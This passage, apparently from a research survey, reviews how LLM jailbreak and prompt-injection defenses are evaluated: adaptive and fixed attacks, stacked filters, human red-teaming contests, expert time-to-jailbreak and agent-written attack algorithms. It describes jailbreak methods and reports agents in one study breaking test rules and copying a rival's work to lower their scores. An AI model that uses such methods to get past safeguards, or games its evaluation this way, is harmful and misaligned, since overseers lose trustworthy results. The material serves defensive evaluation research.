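The same caution applies to RTV, the replacement that Derya and Sunar proposed. RTV measures the refusal signal at three layers and five token positions, and flags prompts whose 15 measurements look unlike those of ordinary requests, whether harmless or harmful. It caught all 164 prompts they had built to beat JBShield. They then designed two attacks against RTV itself, and the better one succeeded on 7% of prompts. Both attacks were variants of GCG and averaged about 515 steps of a 600-step limit, so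 a longer search or a different kind of attack might do better.

RTV did much worse against PAIR, an attack that wasn't designed to beat it. It detected only 58% of PAIR's prompts, compared with 77% for JBShield. A prompt that gets past the detector may not produce a harmful answer, so PAIR's success rate may be lower than the 42% that RTV missed. But a tester who ran only the tailored attacks would have overlooked RTV's most obvious weakness. Fixed attackers are therefore still useful in an evaluation that includes defense-aware ones, because the defense has to withstand both.

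### What happens when defenses are stacked

If every single defense has a weakness, an obvious response is to use several. Whether this works depends on how often they fail on the same prompts. If two defenses let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of a set of attack prompts, the share that gets past both is

$$p_{12} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of defense *i*'s results, counting 1 for a prompt that gets through and 0 for one that doesn't. Two filters that each miss 30% of prompts would together miss 9% if their failures were independent, but about 22% if the correlation were 0.6. An attacker can also search for prompts that get past both, so even a correct calculation for one set of prompts doesn't predict the result of an attack on the whole stack.

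In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this directly. Their stack has seven layers: the perplexity filter, a simpler check for odd tokens, two detectors that read the model's internal representations, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and SmoothLLM. They ran their fluent genetic search against each layer separately and then against whole stacks. They used JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors on Vicuna and repeated everything three times. The search had information about which defenses were in place and could restrict its selection to prompts that got past the blocking ones. It succeeded 74% of the time without any defense.

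They also calculated what a company might predict from the separate tests, by counting the behaviors on which every layer had failed.

| Stack | Best single layer | Predicted from separate tests | Attacked as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Perplexity filter and odd-token check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both internal detectors | 73% | 67% | 75% |
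| One internal detector and the refusal prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Odd-token check and SmoothLLM | 65% | 59% | 66% |

None of the four pairs of defenses did better than its stronger member alone. Six layers together lowered the attack's success rate to 57%, 7 points lower than SmoothLLM alone but 10 points higher than the separate tests predicted. Adding the guard model lowered the rate to 2%, but the guard model alone had already lowered it to 3%, a difference too small for the test to detect.

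Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions among the layers. Randomness in the search probably explains part of it. When they ran the search repeatedly on Vicuna with no defense, successes in different runs correlated at only 0.62. By the formula above, two such runs would both succeed on about 67% of behaviors, although each succeeds on 74%. The separate tests predicted 65% to 67% for three of the four pairs, so the apparent benefit from stacking in those tests would have appeared even if neither layer did anything.

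Stacking also blocked many legitimate requests. Vicuna alone failed to answer 8% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, compared with 26% with the guard model and 83% with all seven layers. The last figure was higher than expected from testing the layers separately, where at least one layer refused only 60% of the requests. The full stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests in a second set.

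The results on Llama 2 were similar where the attack succeeded often enough to measure. Six layers let through 6.3% of attempts, while the predicted rate was 1.3% and the best single layer let through 5.3%. With all seven layers, none of 300 attempts succeeded, but the stack also refused every harmless request.

These figures come from two small, older models and one search method, so they don't show that stacking is useless in general. The full stack's 2% on Vicuna depends especially on the attacker, because it comes from the genetic search, and the attacker model that rewrote its own prompts got past the guard model much more often. The other six layers might stop some of those prompts, but an evaluator would have to run that attacker against the full stack to find out.

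## Human red-teamers compared with automated attackers

Human red-teamers adapt to a defended model as they attack it, without a researcher having to write a new objective or scoring rule for each defense. But they cost far more than a program, so most defense papers leave them out. Studies that include them usually find weaknesses that automated attacks missed. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from human skill, because people and programs rarely attack under the same conditions.

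### Four defenses under both kinds of attack

Li, Han and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison of human and automated attackers in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B on 240 HarmBench behaviors. The four were RR, their name for Circuit Breakers; LAT, which trains a model to resist harmful changes to its internal representations; DERTA, which trains a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer; and CYGNET, a closed model from Gray Swan AI that also uses circuit breaking.

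The automated attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and Zero-Shot, in which a language model writes attack prompts without examples. All six ran at HarmBench's default settings. The human attackers were experienced red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. They worked through a chat window, without access to the model's internals, and each had up to 30 minutes per behavior. If the first attacker only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch. If a reviewer then rejected a claimed success, a third attacker tried.

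| Defense | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks pooled | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The pooled column counts a behavior as broken if any of the six attacks broke it. Human red-teamers' success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the pooled rates on the three open defenses. On DERTA, the six attacks together broke almost twice as many behaviors as the best one alone. On RR and LAT, pooling added less than five points, so a tester who ran all six attacks would still have concluded that both defenses were strong.

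The automated results also ranked the defenses badly. CYGNET looked stronger than RR under automated attack, but people broke it more often than RR. That reversal depends partly on CYGNET's scores of zero under automated attack, which Li and colleagues took from its developers' paper, and that paper may have used a different system prompt. The comparison between RR and LAT doesn't have this problem. The pooled automated attacks broke 20 behaviors on RR and 24 on LAT, nearly a tie, while people broke 124 on RR and 181 on LAT.

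Practice may explain some of the difference between defenses. The red-teamers' written comments suggest they attacked RR first, then DERTA, CYGNET and LAT. One described finding a trick on LAT that they hadn't thought of while working on CYGNET. RR may therefore have faced a less practiced team. RR also failed in an unusual way. Once it produced gibberish, the conversation was usually ruined and the attacker had to go back or start again.

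### What differed besides the attacker

The automated attacks each sent a single message, while the human red-teamers could hold a conversation. Across the four defenses, people succeeded on 685 of 960 combinations of defense and behavior, and about 92% of those successes took more than one turn. The other 57 or so, about 6% of all combinations, took a single message, which is close to the best automated attack's success rate on RR and LAT. But nobody asked the red-teamers to stick to one message, so 6% is a minimum for what they could have done under that rule. Li and colleagues suggest restricting people to one turn as a future experiment.

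Up to three people attacked each behavior, and each could send any number of messages within the 30 minutes and choose among three sampling temperatures. Among the automated attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt had the advantage of being able to read the model's weights. The budgets are hard to equate because the people were limited in minutes and the programs in search steps. Li and colleagues estimate that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, and they caution that an analysis with equal costs might give different results.

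Human jailbreaks probably faced stricter review than automated ones. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o screened the responses and a person checked those it had marked as harmful. For the human attacks, the attacker and a reviewer first had to agree that a jailbreak had succeeded, and GPT-4o's screening then eliminated 6% to 12% of the approved jailbreaks, depending on the defense. GPT-4o could have missed some automated successes, but a check of 100 responses it had rejected found none that were harmful. With a sample of that size, up to about 3% of the rejected responses could still have been harmful. Even if each of the six attacks had lost successes on a different 3% of the behaviors, the pooled rate on RR would rise only to about 26%, half the human rate.

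The gap is real, but it is between a team of experts who could hold a conversation and programs that sent a single message at default settings. We don't yet know whether people are better attackers than programs when both get the same number of turns. That question matters less for judging the defenses, because ordinary chatbot users can also send more than one message. A realistic threat model therefore includes the red-teamers' attacks, most of which the six programs missed.

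The study has no human results for Llama 3 without a defense, so it doesn't show how much harder the defenses made the red-teamers' work. One red-teamer thought the LAT model was only slightly harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, while another called it one of the most challenging models they had attacked.

Li and colleagues also used 43 questions to test RMU, a method for removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model. The red-teamers weren't biologists and struggled to get answers within 30 minutes, so they worked without a time limit, for 240 hours in total. They recovered answers to about 11 more questions than the pooled automated attacks did, a lead of 25.6 percentage points. This lead was smaller than on RR or LAT, even though they spent an average of more than five hours per question.

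### A contest on shared scenarios

The contest that Nasr and colleagues held in 2025 allows a more direct comparison of human and automated attackers, because it shared targets with their evolutionary search. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that an AI agent would read during its task, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The organizers disguised the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defense might be in place.

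The human contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. Each was broken by at least one participant, for a pooled success rate of 100%, while the search broke 69%. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The pooled human success rate rises with the number of participants. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would break it about 95% of the time. The automated search had one run per scenario, with up to 800 queries. Its results varied a lot between runs, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have broken considerably more scenarios. A longer run might not have helped as much, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

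The individual comparison is fairer, but its sample is very small. The best participant's six-point lead is only about two scenarios, and picking the best of three people after the fact favors the human side. Participants also divided their effort unevenly among the scenarios. The search, however, received the verdicts and confidence scores of the filters it attacked, while participants had to work out for themselves why an attempt failed.

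Nine of the 29 scenarios had weaknesses that one run of a strong automated attack failed to find. A developer who relied on that run would have counted those nine as successful defenses. These results don't show that a typical expert beats the automated search.

### Why success per submission misleads

Contest organizers often report the share of submissions that worked. Nasr and colleagues ran matching challenges with and without each of five defenses, on six models per defense. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, the share of submissions that worked was higher with the defense than without it.

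| Defense | Model | Success per submission without defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more than twice as often with PromptGuard as without it, more likely because different people submitted different things to the two challenges than because the filter made the model easier to attack. Beginners may lower the success rate by sending dozens of hopeless attempts, or even by running a script that repeats one prompt. Experts can raise it by continuing after they have won, which this contest encouraged by awarding $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge and deducting points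 for every token.

If 100 people make ten submissions each to a challenge and 100 of the 1,000 submissions work, the success rate is 10%. If 20 of those people then return to shorten their winning prompts and make 50 more submissions each, half of which work, the total becomes 600 successes in 2,000 submissions, or 30%, although the target hasn't changed. Participants could also have reused a working prompt from one challenge on a nearly identical one, which would raise the success rate on whichever they attempted second.

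MELON's results are more consistent, with the rate falling on five of the six models. MELON may have made attacks harder, though the same distortions could have affected these results. A better measure would be the share of people who broke each challenge, or the number of attempts each person needed before their first success, including people who gave up.

A larger contest shows how a low success rate per attempt can hide a serious weakness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that Gray Swan AI ran with AI companies and government institutes. Attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded.

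Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5% per attempt, participants broke Opus 4.5 on 13 of the 37 behaviors in the main rounds (35%), and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate as attempts increased, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use, partly because participants spread their effort unevenly. Participants could also see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, which real attackers usually can't.

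A few skilled people had a large influence on the results. One participant contributed all 63 attacks based on a template that worked, with minor changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other widely effective templates each came from one person. A contest's result therefore depends on who enters, and a single new participant might break a target that survived an earlier contest.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the contest's successful attacks against every model as a static set. None of the attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. A static set written by humans can therefore still be a weak test, since one collected from easily broken models would have made Opus 4.5 look invulnerable.

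Gray Swan has repeated the contest with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, and describes a new three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agents in production. Automated attackers have meanwhile improved on the original scenarios. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports higher success rates there for an automated attacker than for the human contestants.

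Human attackers can also help a defense's designers without producing a meaningful success rate. *CommandSans* (2025) is a defense that removes instructions from the data an agent reads. Its designers gave expert attackers the agent's architecture and source code and withheld only the trained weights. The attackers found two strategies that worked. The designers then retrained the defense, and in a test that only replayed known attacks, the new version stopped every successful variant of the tokenizer-based strategy.

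### When automation came out ahead

One large dataset appears to contradict the others. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with security puzzles such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret string. They report success rates across 30 challenges of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones.

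To calculate these rates, Mulla and colleagues counted all of one user's attempts on one challenge as a single effort, which succeeded if the user ever solved the challenge. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Of about 6,600 efforts, only 347 involved any automation. In 187 of those, the user also attacked by hand, and these mixed efforts were counted as automated whichever method found the solution. The success rate was 76.9% for purely automated efforts and 63.1% for mixed ones.

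Users chose when to automate, so the two groups may have faced different challenges. They had more reason to write a script when they couldn't solve a challenge quickly by hand. On two challenges, nobody succeeded manually, but about half of those who used automation did. On the most popular challenge, manual efforts succeeded slightly more often, at 33% compared with 27% for automated ones.

However, the mix of challenges doesn't explain the overall gap. When each challenge's manual success rate is weighted by how often people used automation on it, the average is about 47%, almost the same as the overall manual rate. Automation was common on some easy challenges and some hard ones, so the effects roughly cancel.

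Differences between users are a more plausible explanation. The median user made only 18 attempts, and 41% of users never solved anything, so the manual group includes many people who tried a few prompts and left. Anyone who wrote a script was probably more skilled and more determined. The method of sorting sessions strengthens this effect because it partly separates people who persisted from people who didn't. Mulla and colleagues first labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier that relied most heavily on the number of requests. They acknowledge that their method probably labeled some manual sessions as automated.

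Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged 8. An attack with a 0.5% chance of working each time would succeed at least once in about 4% of sessions with 8 attempts and 91% of sessions with 472. A program's ability to keep trying is an advantage, but the data can't separate its effect from that of the quality of the attempts.

Crucible's automation also differs from the fixed attackers in defense papers. Mulla and colleagues describe a program that sent 614 variations on a request for one hidden database table, using details specific to that puzzle. Such a script is closer to a defense-aware attack than to PAIR at its default settings. Crucible's results are therefore compatible with those of Li and colleagues, since a person who adapts a program to a particular target may do better than either a person typing by hand or an unadapted program.

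### Expert time as a measure

When experts eventually break every target, their success rate is 100% and can't distinguish strong defenses from weak ones, but evaluators can still report how long the experts took. The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. By then, the institute's red team had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, in every system it tested.

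The institute compared two systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak the second. The first only required finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, while the second required a new one. The resulting attacks performed similarly.

This measure has clear advantages over an ASR from a fixed attacker, because the experts adapt to each defense and the result is a time, which relates to what an attack would cost. But Davies (2025), who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, calls it "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The time depends on the team's skill and on what it already knows. Publishing a jailbreak can reduce the time from hours to minutes without any change to the system, and the institute expects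 that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a new one.

Luck matters too, because the institute gives only one time for each system. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work, and that two systems are equally hard to break. The chance that one of them takes at least *r* times as long as the other is

$$P = \frac{2}{1+r}$$

For *r* = 40, this is about 5%, so a 40-fold difference between two single measurements is only moderate evidence on its own. A publicly known attack was enough for the first system, while the second required a new one, and this is better evidence that the second was stronger.

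The 40-fold figure also shouldn't be taken as a measure of general progress, since biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended categories. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreak times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Reporting a single number of expert hours for a whole model would hide these differences.

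Experts may also have access that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI says it gave the institute's team prototypes of its safeguards, let the team read its safety monitors' reasoning, and switched off some protections so that the team could test others separately. An outsider would probably need longer to find the same jailbreak, so times measured with different access aren't comparable.

For cyberattacks, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. The six hours can't be compared with the earlier seven to show a trend, because the systems and the kinds of misuse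 differ.

The time experts need to break a model also depends on their automated tools. In another test that The Star describes, the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated questions and prompts to a model that had refused a request. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With better tools, the same experts could need fewer hours even if safeguards stayed the same.

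Average time to jailbreak can also mislead if it counts only successful attacks. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, successful jailbreaks took an average of 13.9 minutes on RR and 17.3 minutes on LAT, which makes LAT look harder to break. But people succeeded on only 51.7% of behaviors on RR, compared with 75.4% on LAT. The RR average omits the attempts that ran out of time, which an evaluator should record as taking more than 30 minutes.

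Some evaluators now estimate how much money an attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, compares what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. The two findings are consistent if that jailbreak cost more than $14,000 to find, or if its discoverers used a method FAR.AI hadn't tried.

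## Attempts to build a stronger standard attacker

Expert red-teamers are expensive, and the strength of a defense-aware attack depends on its designer's skill. A strong enough standard attacker would ease both problems. Any group could run the same program without special skill, readers could compare the results, and people testing a defense could no longer choose a weak attack. Image recognition researchers got such a program in 2020, and several groups have since tried to build one for language models.

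### How AutoAttack works

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an influential set of guidelines, urged designers to try to defeat their own defenses and called tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein found that researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could still get the evaluation wrong. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a reliable test that worked without tuning for each new defense, so they built one, AutoAttack.

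AutoAttack changes an image's pixels slightly, within a fixed limit, to make a model misclassify it. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and needs no gradients. AutoAttack runs the four in sequence, trying each one only on images that the earlier ones failed to break, and counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds.

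In ordinary projected gradient descent, the tester has to choose a step size, and a bad choice can make the attack fail. Croce and Hein's version starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps helped or if the best result has stopped improving, then continues from the best image found so far.

They also changed the objective for one of the two gradient attacks. When a model is very confident, the usual loss has a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A defense can cause this just by multiplying all the model's class scores by 1,000, which doesn't change any of its decisions. Croce and Hein's alternative is a ratio:

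$$\text{ratio} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{1st}} - s_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the score of the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score of any other class, and $s_{\text{1st}}$ and $s_{\text{3rd}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the ratio. On one defended model, the attack left 80% of images correctly classified when it used the usual loss and 41% when it used a version of this ratio.

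Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 models from recent papers, and separately on some randomized defenses. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. AutoAttack's figure was lower than the published one for 48 of the 49 models. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One defense's robust accuracy fell from a published 31.4% to 0%. Several defenses presented as the most robust yet were weaker than a training method from 2018.

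Using several attacks mattered because each could fail badly on its own. On one model, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79% to 20%. Croce and Hein proposed the combination as the "minimal test" for any new defense, not as the ultimate attack.

### Where defense-aware attacks still beat it

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to rank more than 120 models. It excluded defenses that behave randomly, run an optimization procedure on each input, or have gradients that are generally zero. These defenses often obstruct standard attacks without making a model much more robust, and no standard test worked well on them.

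AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack does noticeably better than the gradient attacks, because an attacker with gradients should normally have the advantage. The model that prompted this rule had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once reduced it to 7.4%.

A larger failure involved a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and from several layers of the model. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), including Croce and Hein, attacked it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The first row below is ordinary projected gradient descent, and each later row adds one change to the attack above it.

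| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| Gradients averaged over the defense's randomness | 27.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

The biggest improvement came from recognizing that the defense's unusual rule for combining predictions hid the gradients. None of the changes required a new technique. But tailored attacks can contain mistakes. One of the defense's designers found a bug in an earlier version of the re-test that allowed pixel changes ten times larger than the limit. A widely used standard program is less likely to contain such an error.

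Ensemble Everything Everywhere is randomized, so RobustBench's rules would have excluded it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes other randomized combinations of models with near-record accuracy under AutoAttack and almost none under adaptive attacks. When AutoAttack detects randomness in a model, it gives a warning that testers can easily miss. AutoAttack's good record therefore depends partly on testers using it only on the kinds of defense it suits.

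### Why language models have no equivalent

Most language-model targets would break RobustBench's rules, because chatbot outputs are usually partly random and a separate filter may give the attacker no gradient. Success is also less clear-cut for jailbreaks, which need a judge, than for image attacks, which succeed when the model changes its answer.

In June 2026, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* set out six requirements for a standard jailbreak attacker and argued that no existing attack met them all.

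| Requirement | What it means | Example of an attack that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Needs only the target's text replies | GCG needs the weights |
| Efficiency | Keeps the total cost of training, sampling and judging low | Nasr and colleagues' attacks need a lot of computing power |
| Transfer | Works on new behaviors and new models | GCG's suffixes often fail on other models |
| Harmfulness | Finds more harmful answers as computation increases | Best-of-N doesn't optimize for harm |
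| Applicability | Needs little manual work and few target calls | Hand-written templates need new work for each target |
| Adapting | Uses the target's responses to adjust itself | AmpleGCG's generator learns nothing from a new target |

The last requirement is weaker than requiring a defense-aware attack. An "adapting" attack adjusts itself automatically, without anyone studying the defense and changing the method, so it is still a fixed attacker, though possibly a much better one than PAIR or GCG.

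### Training an attacker against each target

Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) is an attack meant to meet these requirements. Its attacker is a small language model that fills in blanks in a text instead of writing from left to right. Given a harmful behavior, it produces many prompts of 32 tokens each. The target answers them, and the StrongREJECT judge scores the answers. IHO then pairs prompts whose answers scored high with prompts whose answers scored low, and trains the attacker to prefer the higher-scoring prompt in each pair. The improved attacker writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

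PAIR's attacker model also receives the target's replies, but the attacker's weights never change. IHO updates the attacker's weights, so the attacker can apply what it learns to other behaviors. The target can be any system that returns text, including a model behind a filter.

The researchers trained one attacker per target on 60 of JailbreakBench's behaviors, then tested it on those 60 and on the remaining 40. They compared IHO with six other attacks, including GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N. Each attack could use up to 512 target responses per behavior, except PAIR's default version, which had a smaller budget. They also ran PAIR with the full 512. For each target, the table compares IHO with the best of the other attacks.

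| Target | Best other attack, 60 training behaviors | IHO, same behaviors | Best other attack, 40 new behaviors | IHO, same behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no defense | 73% | 73% | 72% | 80% |
| with Circuit Breakers | 32% | 62% | 25% | 72% |
| with Circuit Breakers and a detector | 13% | 35% | 20% | 57% |
| with LAT | 22% | 55% | 38% | 45% |
| with continuous adversarial training | 42% | 57% | 45% | 53% |

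On the undefended model, IHO did no better than Best-of-N on the training behaviors, but it had an advantage once there was a defense. On the training behaviors, Circuit Breakers reduced GCG's success rate from 53% to 0%, but IHO's only from 73% to 62%. A tester who used only GCG would therefore conclude that the defense stops everything, even though it helps only modestly against IHO.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. On the 40 new behaviors, IHO led by only three behaviors on LAT and three on continuous adversarial training, which could be chance. The success rates also come from the judge that IHO trains against, and they were lower when humans checked them, especially on Circuit Breakers.

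IHO also falls short of the strongest known attacks, so its result is clearly not the worst case for a defense. Li and colleagues' human red-teamers succeeded on 75% of HarmBench's behaviors against LAT, and Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack succeeded on all the HarmBench behaviors they tried against Circuit Breakers. The behaviors and judges differ from those in IHO's test, so the gaps are only approximate.

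The most realistic test used GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind an undisclosed content filter. With 128 attempts per behavior, the two comparison attacks succeeded on 22.5% and 27.5% of behaviors, according to the judge. IHO succeeded on 85% when trained on GLM-5.3-Flash and on 92.5% when trained on an open Qwen model. The researchers suggest that the less robust Qwen model gave IHO more successes to learn from early in training. Transfer worked less well between models that differed greatly in robustness, so training an attacker once can't replace training it against each target.

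The researchers first planned to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, although they had a research access grant, and they avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons. Even a good standard attacker is of limited use to outsiders if companies block them from running it.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

IHO trains an attacker with a fixed procedure. *Claudini*, which first appeared in March 2026, automates the design of the attack algorithm. An AI agent receives the code and results of 33 published white-box attacks, along with a script that scores new attacks under a fixed computing budget. The agent writes an algorithm, submits it, studies the result and tries again, typically for about 100 rounds.

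The first target was OpenAI's safety classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. An attack succeeded if the classifier labeled a harmful request as safe, so the success rates measure how often an attack gets past a filter, not how often it produces a harmful answer. The agents reached an 80% success rate in the better of two independent runs and 75% in the other, compared with 48% for the best published attack. They developed their algorithms on a single request. The published attack reached a lower loss than theirs on that request, but a much higher loss on new requests.

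In another experiment, agents used three small models to develop algorithms that search for inputs forcing a model to print random sequences of tokens. The best algorithms were then tested on the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the injection-resistant model that Nasr and colleagues had already broken with a different search. On 50 held-out instructions, the attacker had to make the model print a specified word. The agents' best algorithms succeeded every time, while the best published attack succeeded 82% of the time even after automatic tuning. The agents had never worked on MetaSecAlign or on prompt injection, so the improvement came from better general-purpose search.

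The agents mostly recombined known ideas. Of the two best algorithms against the safety classifier, one merged two published attacks and the other combined a published attack with a standard way to escape dead ends in a search. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss on the practice task to 0.12 when it had the full library, but only to 2.12 when it started with just GCG and internet access. These agents might therefore do worse against an unusual defense for which the literature offers no useful starting point.

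The agents also exploited weaknesses in the test. After running out of real improvements, one agent made its suffixes longer than the rules allowed, tried many random seeds, and started new runs from earlier solutions. This lowered the loss on the development request but didn't help on new ones. Another agent found a rival's work on the same computers and began copying it. A tester who uses such agents therefore needs to hide some behaviors from them and prevent them from changing the limits.

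*Claudini* proposes that any new defense should at least withstand attacks developed by AI agents. The standard would then be a process for designing attacks rather than a particular algorithm. When agents work directly on the defended model, as they did with the safety classifier, they produce defense-aware attacks without a human expert. But all of *Claudini*'s attacks need access to the target's gradients, so they don't suit most commercial systems.

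*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) applies a similar approach to black-box targets. A coding agent edits a program that writes jailbreak prompts, and a separate test harness runs the program and scores the results. To test whether rewriting the program helps, the paper compares three agents, each given 30 rounds against GPT-4.1. In the final rounds, success averaged 46% for the agent that could change only numerical settings, 64% for the one that could also add prompt templates, and 79% for the one that could rewrite the whole program. The comparison used only one target, but it suggests that tuning an existing attack captures only part of the possible improvement.

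The researchers then selected successful prompts to create two static sets, at a total cost of about $116. The first set, developed on four moderately defended models, averaged a 40% success rate on five models the agent hadn't attacked, compared with 23% for the best existing prompt set. But its success rate was only 3% on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. When the agent worked directly on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, its initial techniques stalled at 1% to 2%, and it had to develop different ones. The resulting prompts reached 12% on GPT-5.4 and 27% on o4-mini.

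### Why a frozen attacker weakens

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how the general abilities of the attacker and target models affect whether an attack succeeds. They first fine-tuned the attacker models not to refuse, then measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 50 HarmBench behaviors.

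More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. If *a* and *t* are the exam scores of the attacker and target, the typical relationship across targets was

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = 1.73\,\bigl(\operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t)\bigr) - 0.79, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. By this formula, it would succeed on 68% of behaviors against a target that scored 40%, on 31% against an equally capable target, and on 5% against a target that scored 85%. If a benchmark keeps the same attacker model for several years, its success rates could therefore fall steadily as targets become more capable, even if attackers with newer models still succeed as often as before.

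Exam scores are only a rough guide to attacking or defending ability. Four early Llama models were much more robust than the trend predicted, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. Panfilov and colleagues also warned that specialized training might make a weak model a much stronger attacker than its exam score implies. IHO seems to be an example, since its 8-billion-parameter attacker often jailbroke GLM-5.3-Flash.

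The forecast that human red-teaming will lose effectiveness is more speculative. It models a human red-teamer as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%, although people can learn from each attempt and use automated tools.

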